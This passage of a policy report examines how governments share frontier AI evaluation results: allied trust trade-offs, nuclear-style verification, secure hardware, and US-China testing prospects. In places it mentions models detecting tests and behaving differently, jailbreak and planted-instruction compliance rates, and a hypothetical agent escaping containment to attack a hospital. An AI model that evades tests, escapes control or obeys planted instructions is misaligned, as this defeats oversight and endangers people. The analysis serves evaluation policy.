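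The home government can also run a test that the partner has written. This gives the partner a score on the tasks it cares about, perhaps in its own language, without access to the model. The partner has to trust that the home government used the right model, tried hard to get good results from it and reported the score honestly. It can check some of this by asking the home government to run the same test on an open-weight model, then running that test itself. If the two scores differ by much, something has gone wrong. Matching scores are weaker evidence, since a dishonest government could test the open model properly and make little effort with the secret one. The partner's tasks may also show the home government where the partner's own systems are weak.

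With remote access, the partner's staff question the model themselves while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can follow up on surprising answers and read full transcripts. They still have to trust that the model on the server is the one the developer will release, and that nobody changes it during the test. A spy could steal a tester's account, and the developer may be able to read the test tasks. The home government can also end the access, a risk that Britain and India have reason to recognize. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada's government got access to Claude Mythos Preview through its national cybersecurity agency when Anthropic expanded the list of participants from about 50 to roughly 200. That agency is part of Canada's signals intelligence service, which already shares intelligence with the United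 States.

In a joint classified test, security-cleared staff from both governments work on the same model and see nearly everything. Each side mainly has to trust that the other hasn't held back its best attacks and that the developer supplied the right model. One disloyal or careless person could leak a lot. Secrecy rules can also stop a partner from using what it has learned, because a government normally needs the sender's permission to pass on classified information. Governments have not said publicly whether they have run a fully joint classified test on a frontier model.

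### One invented case

Suppose an American company is about to release a model. American testers find that it takes over a simulated hospital network in eight of ten runs, using an unknown flaw in records software that Norwegian hospitals also use. The simulation copies a real American military hospital. Norway wants to know how much danger its hospitals are in.

| What the Americans share | What Norway learns | What it takes on trust | How it could fail |
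|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | How to build a hospital test | That Washington will warn it about serious results | Norway can't test the model until release, when its hospitals are already exposed |
| Verdict only | The model is above the American threshold for hacking | The tasks, the effort, the threshold and the report | Norway doesn't know that hospitals are at risk and protects its power grid first |
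| A Norwegian test, run by American staff | How often the model takes over a simulated Norwegian hospital | That the Americans used the right model and tried hard | The Americans learn where Norwegian hospitals are weak |
| Remote access | What the model does when Norwegian testers direct it | That the same model will go on sale | The developer sees the tasks, or Washington ends the access halfway through |
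| A joint classified test | The flaw, the eight successes and how the model achieved them | That the Americans held back nothing important | Norway may not warn its hospitals without American permission |

If remote access is not available, having American staff run the Norwegian test looks like the best compromise. Norway would get an answer to its own question, and the test would reveal nothing about the American military hospital. Norway could reduce the risk to itself by simulating a typical hospital instead of a real one.

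The hospitals most need a patch, which the software's maker could send out without mentioning the model or the military hospital. But Norway would still not know what else the model can break into.

### What the Canadian institute would publish and withhold

The Canadian institute's July 2026 paper addresses the question of disclosure that the Network's members had left open. UK AISI described the paper as a case for "maximum transparency".

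The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish, at a minimum, what a test is for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. They should also explain how they calculated the score and how far humans checked any automatic scores. If an AI judge did the scoring, they should include its version and prompt.

The institute would withhold three kinds of material. The first is datasets that are dangerous in themselves, such as questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators would instead describe how they built and checked these datasets, perhaps with a few synthetic examples. The second is the techniques that got past a model's safeguards, since publishing them would give attackers step-by-step instructions. The third is part of each harmless test, so that developers can't train on it. That part may have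 to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones.

Evaluators would give different audiences different amounts of detail. In the hospital case, they could tell the public that the model succeeded in eight of ten runs, which version they tested, and how uncertain the result is. Trusted governments could receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. The developer might need the full record of vulnerabilities in its safeguards to fix them.

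This arrangement is sensible, and most of it would require little work from evaluators. Deciding whom to trust is harder. The Canadian institute considers the Network's members suitable to receive methods for getting past safeguards, but it doesn't say how Norway or Brazil could qualify. Its reasons for secrecy cover only misuse and spoiled tests, and it gives no advice on handling a government that wants to hide its own weak systems or a developer that calls an embarrassing result a trade secret.

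### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A case in December 2026 tested how much allies share. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to a joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

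The public first heard from the government, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Robinson (2026) notes in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* that the agencies named no company. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

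Britain confirmed the finding a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms "currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also publicly agreed with the American assessment.

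The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, which probably explains the difference.

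The case shows that close allies can share a very sensitive finding. But they did it through an existing intelligence partnership, and neither the Network nor UK AISI seems to have played a part. Less than three months earlier, the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from UK AISI, so a government can apparently trust an ally's cyber agency with a secret while restricting what the ally's AI testers may see. Washington also kept control over what Britain could tell others.

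Cryptographic findings are also easier to share than most findings about AI, because a partner can check a weakness without access to the model that found it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the finder of a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, can send the code and let others confirm that it recovers secret keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if an expert confirms that the theorem describes the right problem. Whitehouse did not explain how Britain had confirmed the discovery. If the Americans supplied the mathematics, British specialists could have checked it without the model, whereas nobody could check the result in the hospital case without running the model.

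Knowing about one weakness also doesn't tell Britain how many more the models could find. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies gave the NSA this warning. If the report is right, allies need to know what the models can do, as well as the weakness they found. The same report likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

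### What the other governments could do

A government that isn't told what the companies found could still protect itself. The NSA has published steps that any organisation can follow to find where it relies on vulnerable cryptography, decide which systems matter most, and replace those first. The organisation should also prioritise equipment whose cryptography is hard to update later. The post-quantum standards are public too, so Kenya or Brazil can adopt them without access to the companies' findings.

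These governments can't judge how quickly to act, because the organisations that know more have set different timetables. A ministry in Nairobi with a limited budget has to guess which one to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to post-quantum protection from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. Britain, which had received the classified briefing, kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Some of the variation may reflect different starting points, since Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

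Germany's cybersecurity agency responded with a similar call for stronger encryption, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the American concern, and that the German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines. But in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, Clark and Roussi (2026) found European officials and researchers worried about having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their infrastructure.

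They have some reason to worry, since the NSA also collects foreign intelligence and could use a weakness that others haven't repaired. Its public warning is evidence that it didn't want only to exploit the weakness, because then it would have stayed silent. But outsiders can't tell how long the NSA knew before it warned them.

Secrecy may not protect anyone for long either. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third laboratory may well do the same, and that laboratory need not be American. KIberblick's *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering strict conditions on cryptography research with AI, and doubts that these conditions would protect much. The two companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In this case, the authorities could at least recommend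 a remedy without revealing the flaw. If a model gave dangerous help with biology, there might be no remedy ready to recommend.

### How nuclear inspectors check what they may not see

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many states have given the International Atomic Energy Agency wider inspection rights under the Additional Protocol. The protocol allows managed access, which means a state may limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build weapons. The limits must still let inspectors give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The chemical weapons treaty has similar rules, under which a state can cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to inspect.

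Random sampling would suit AI tests well. In the hospital case, the Americans could black out the details of the military hospital and let Norwegian officials pick transcripts at random to read. If the Americans had falsified 20 of 100 transcripts, a random sample of ten would miss all the false ones only about 10% of the time. The officials would still have to recognise any false transcript in their sample.

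Information barriers hide even more. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check plutonium from weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. With an information barrier, a detector measures radiation from a closed container, a computer compares the readings with agreed limits, and inspectors see only a green or red light. Green could mean, for instance, that the container holds at least a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

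Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show green. One remedy is for the host to supply ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one for the measurement and take apart the other nine, which have never been near a weapon. If the host rigs one device, it has only a one in ten chance of avoiding detection.

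States without nuclear weapons can help design information barriers. British and Norwegian scientists built one together, and in a 2009 exercise Norway played the nuclear-armed state while Britain played the inspector. A country without a frontier AI developer could similarly help design the checks it will later have to rely on.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing a warhead with one already known to be genuine, without revealing the measurements of either. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 30 counts to a detector. The host secretly loads the detector with 70 counts in advance, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 100. The inspectors see 100 and learn nothing about the 30. A fake that adds only 20 brings the total to 90, which reveals the mismatch. The host could load 80 for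 the fake, but the inspectors choose at random which of the two loaded detectors to use on the fake and which to use on the known genuine warhead. A host who cheats therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3% chance of getting through five rounds.

Scientists have demonstrated parts of these systems in laboratories and exercises, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a state has dismantled its warheads.

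### Checking a model without revealing it

The simplest tool for AI is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint. The developer could give Norway the fingerprint of the tested model, and a trusted inspector could later compare it with the model on sale. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights. This technology is mature and cheap, but it only shows whether two files are identical, so a small, harmless update would change the fingerprint, but weakening a filter outside the model would not.

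Secure hardware can protect the tasks as well as the weights. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. They can also produce a signed record of which program they ran. The American developer could load its model into such a machine, and Norway could load its hospital tasks. Both would inspect the test program beforehand, and the machine would release only the agreed score.

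The non-profit OpenMined tried this in a pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic, using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a similar prototype, which ran common benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1. Both are encouraging, but neither involved a frontier model attacking a simulated network for many hours.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with these keys can forge the signed statements. This matters a great deal when the developer owns the building that houses the server. Guards from both governments could watch the machine, but a partner would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American.

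Cryptographic proofs need no special chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can show another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer while keeping the weights secret.

So far these proofs are too slow for demanding tests. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are much larger, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British test network used 73.1 million tokens. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens and took 15 minutes, proving one such run would take about 380 days, even for the 13-billion-parameter model. Using many computers in parallel would shorten this, and later methods may be much faster. For now, proofs are more practical for a few randomly chosen answers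 than for a whole hacking test.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

A green light for an AI model would mean only that the model had failed certain tasks under certain conditions, whereas one for plutonium rests on physical measurements that rival states accept.

Inspectors can seal and count containers of plutonium, but a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, test one copy and use a modified one inside the company. Fingerprints help only with the copies that inspectors know about. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

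The most important difference between verifying warheads and testing AI models is how a host would cheat. A state that is supposed to dismantle its warheads may try to pass off a fake as genuine, which a good detector can catch. But a government that wants a dangerous model to look harmless can run the genuine model on the agreed tasks and stop before it shows what it can do. The secure hardware would still sign a truthful statement of the test, and the model's fingerprint would match.

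## Whether the United States and China can assess models together

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese. China is outside the Network, and neither government signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. Criminals could use either country's models against the other, and neither government can order the other's developers to hold a model back. But to assess models together, each country would have to show its rival something about a technology it wants for its own economy and armed forces.

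### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting did not lead to a regular dialogue. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of this discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng the two sides' first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*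 (2026).

After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments published the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

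The two texts also use different names for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if an agreement used the word without defining it, a party could argue that today's models are not covered.

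Neither passage mentions testing, and both leave the channel vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The details still seemed open a week later, when *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the American proposal as still to come.

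### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) also reports that he hoped to exchange norms for testing models. He was describing a hope that the two countries would compare methods for testing models before release, not that they would test models together.

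Nothing public shows that even this exchange took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of their 19 November meeting, reports that Xi wanted more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account doesn't mention model tests, the dialogue or the incident channel.

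Bessent reported a different result the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, and neither side has described a way to check it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, which neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned.

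By early December, neither government appears to have confirmed a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have held one on the sidelines in Shenzhen. Bessent and He discussed AI in September, which could count as a meeting, but their governments had not yet announced the dialogue. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first session would take place and who would attend, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, 华尔街见闻 reports. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

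Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

### How China tests AI

China requires some testing before release, which the United States does not. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

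These Chinese rules mainly control what a chatbot tells its users. A model that can break into a company network could still pass, so an American official would learn little from a Chinese pass about the dangers that CAISI tests for.

Other Chinese bodies study those dangers. The China AI Safety and Development Association includes Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, published a framework under which developers should strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a "yellow line" and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a "red line". The laboratory then tested American and Chinese models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It found that several models had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red line.

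The Chinese government has its own framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025. It grades risk in five levels according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The revised version puts more emphasis on loss of human control and on misuse involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and, like the Network's documents, doesn't set a score at which a model counts as too dangerous.

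Chinese and American testers therefore share much of their vocabulary. An engineer from Shanghai AI Laboratory and one from CAISI could probably agree quite quickly on what a test of self-replication should measure, but their governments would find it harder to agree on who may see the result.

### What China wants from international governance

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It supported risk-based testing and assessment, opposed exclusive groups and wanted the United Nations to have the central role. Its 2025 proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation puts more weight on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. The Chinese government could easily see the Network as one of the exclusive groups it opposes,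 since the Network's ten members include the United States and several American allies.

The US government objects to global governance of AI, the other half of the Chinese position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

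The question of whether to include other countries affects even a modest plan for joint tests. An account linked to Chinese state media, republished in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested three directions for the November talks: defining and grading major risks, setting rules for reporting incidents, and giving more countries a say. The United States could accept the first two and still reject the third. A purely bilateral arrangement would suit Kratsios, but China would find it hard to reconcile with its promise to speak for countries that aren't taking part.

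### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already assesses Chinese models without China's help, because many Chinese developers publish the weights. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It measured ability, cost, security and political content.

The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gap in software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated what CAISI considered misleading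 Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

The safeguard results are useful to anyone who runs DeepSeek's models, but CAISI didn't test those models and the closed American ones in the same way. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, without the filters DeepSeek puts around its online service, whereas it reached the closed American models through their developers' services. Testing without the filters is realistic for a criminal with a downloaded copy, but it may overstate the danger when someone uses DeepSeek's website. In its own tests, published with a paper in *Nature* the same month, DeepSeek also found that attempts to get round safeguards greatly increased harmful answers, and that its filters helped.

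The political test makes the whole report easier for China to dismiss. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to score models against the American list of misleading narratives, and CAISI would be unlikely to accept a Chinese test of socialist values. Assessors don't need either test to find out whether a model can, for example, attack a power grid.

The Chinese government does not appear to have publicly answered the measurements in technical detail. In February 2025, when several governments restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry had already objected in general terms to what it called the overstretching of national security and the politicisation of technology.

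In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months. In July, CAISI and UK AISI found Kimi K3 well behind in cyber capability. Each estimate comes from an organisation with an interest in the answer. If a Chinese tester ran the same tasks, the results could show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks.

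One-sided testing also gives the United States less reason to cooperate. CAISI can examine Kimi K3 at any time, while Chinese testers can reach the strongest American models only from outside, if at all. China would gain more access from an exchange, so it would have to offer something the United States can't already download, such as early access or results from closed models. This would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

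### Copied models, chips and the fear of teaching a rival

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three American security agencies made similar accusations against six companies on 8 September. A week later, Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil from closed American models, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026).

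Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. They may all be right about different companies, since Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

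For joint testing, the size of the effect matters less than how closely testing resembles distillation. A tester and a distiller both send a model many hard tasks and keep the answers. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British test network would involve almost 900 million tokens. Much of that would be text the model read, but the rest would show, step by step, how a leading model attacks a network. American officials have good reason not to give such transcripts to an institute with close ties to Chinese developers, but they could share a success rate with much less risk.

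Export controls are a different obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. If American law treats a foreigner's use of a model as an export, as the Commerce Department did in June, a Chinese tester would need an American licence to query a closed model.

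In May, Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. It would be reasonable for Chinese officials to conclude that Washington wants to spread American rules and will lose interest if the gap closes, and for American officials to suspect that China wants the talks to help it catch up.

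### Dangers that both governments fear

The case for cooperation is strongest where an accident in one country would hurt the other and a rival would learn little from a shared test. The clearest example is a model that escapes its developer's control. Xi and Bessent have both called for human control of AI, and the Chinese framework lists loss of control as a risk. Terrorists who use a model to make a biological weapon would also threaten both countries, whichever one built the model.

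Whether a test is worth sharing depends heavily on what it measures, as an invented example shows. Suppose an escaped model would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of one escaping from a Chinese laboratory is 2% a year. If sharing an American test of containment halved that chance, it would prevent an average of 10 units of harm a year. The test would be worth sharing unless it also helped Chinese developers in ways that did the United States more than 10 units of harm a year. Sharing a set of advanced hacking tasks might lower the chance of an escape only to 1.9%, which would prevent an average of one unit a year. Washington should not share those tasks, because they would also give Chinese hackers valuable practice material.

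Joint assessment is difficult because few tests are purely protective. A developer could use a test for deception to train a model to deceive more carefully. In biology, where the test questions themselves are dangerous, the two governments might agree on what help a model must never give while each keeps its own questions secret.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way on nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. The officials relied on estimates from seismic waves, which some American scientists thought were too high because waves travelled differently through the rock at the main Soviet site. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site. The two sides learned how to compare their instruments without exchanging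 weapon designs, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

Frontier models are harder to measure than explosions, and the governments that measured explosions had already agreed on a limit to check. But the dispute between DeepSeek and CAISI over whether the gap is three or eight months is also partly about measurement methods, and both sides could compare those methods on a model they already have.

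### The steps open to them

Five steps are available, and only the incident channel has clear agreement from both governments.

| Step | What each side would reveal | What it would gain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Which dangers it takes seriously | Both mean the same thing by a serious incident or loss of control | Not agreed; a Chinese state-linked account suggested it for the talks |
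| Incident alerts | That something went wrong, and perhaps which model or system failed | Time to protect its own systems, and less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Agreed in principle in September; no public rules on what to report or when |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it designs and scores tests | Better tests at home | Bessent expected it; no public sign that it has begun |
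| Parallel tests of the same open model | Its scores and some of its testers' skill | Evidence on whether the two countries' results are comparable | Not agreed |
| Exchange of results on closed or unreleased models | What its best models can do, and possibly when they will launch | Early warning of a dangerous model | Not agreed |

Agreeing on definitions reveals the least information, and the other steps depend on it. Suppose an AI agent from a laboratory in Hangzhou escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese government would have to know whether this counts as an incident before deciding whether to use the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question about nuclear weapons in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate one.

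In the Hangzhou case, the Chinese government might delay an alert because it would reveal to the US that a Chinese model can break into hospitals and that the laboratory's containment failed. It might wait in the hope that nobody would trace the attack. It might also not answer if the US government called. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face such a crisis. Regular practice alerts about minor, harmless events would be an easy way to form one.

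Parallel tests of open models would add evidence that neither government has now. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run the same tasks on Kimi K3 and on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so that the tests covered developers from both countries. Both institutes can already download these models, so neither would gain new access. They could start with containment tasks in a simulated network and leave out hacking and biology. Each would fix its settings in advance, and they would exchange scores on the same day, so that neither could adjust its results after seeing the other's.

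American and Chinese testers' first scores would probably differ, as American and Singaporean scores did in the Network's pilot, even though those two countries trust each other far more. Both sides would therefore need to agree beforehand to look for errors in code and settings before accusing each other of cheating, and to share enough of their logs to find those errors. If they could not exchange logs even on a public model, there would be little point in negotiating over secret models.

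Exchanging results on closed models would require much more trust. The United States might exaggerate a model's abilities to deter an attack, and China might understate them to avoid new export controls. Confidential verification could eventually help, but it can't yet show whether testers made a full effort. For now, the two governments have promised to tell each other about accidents but have not publicly defined the term.
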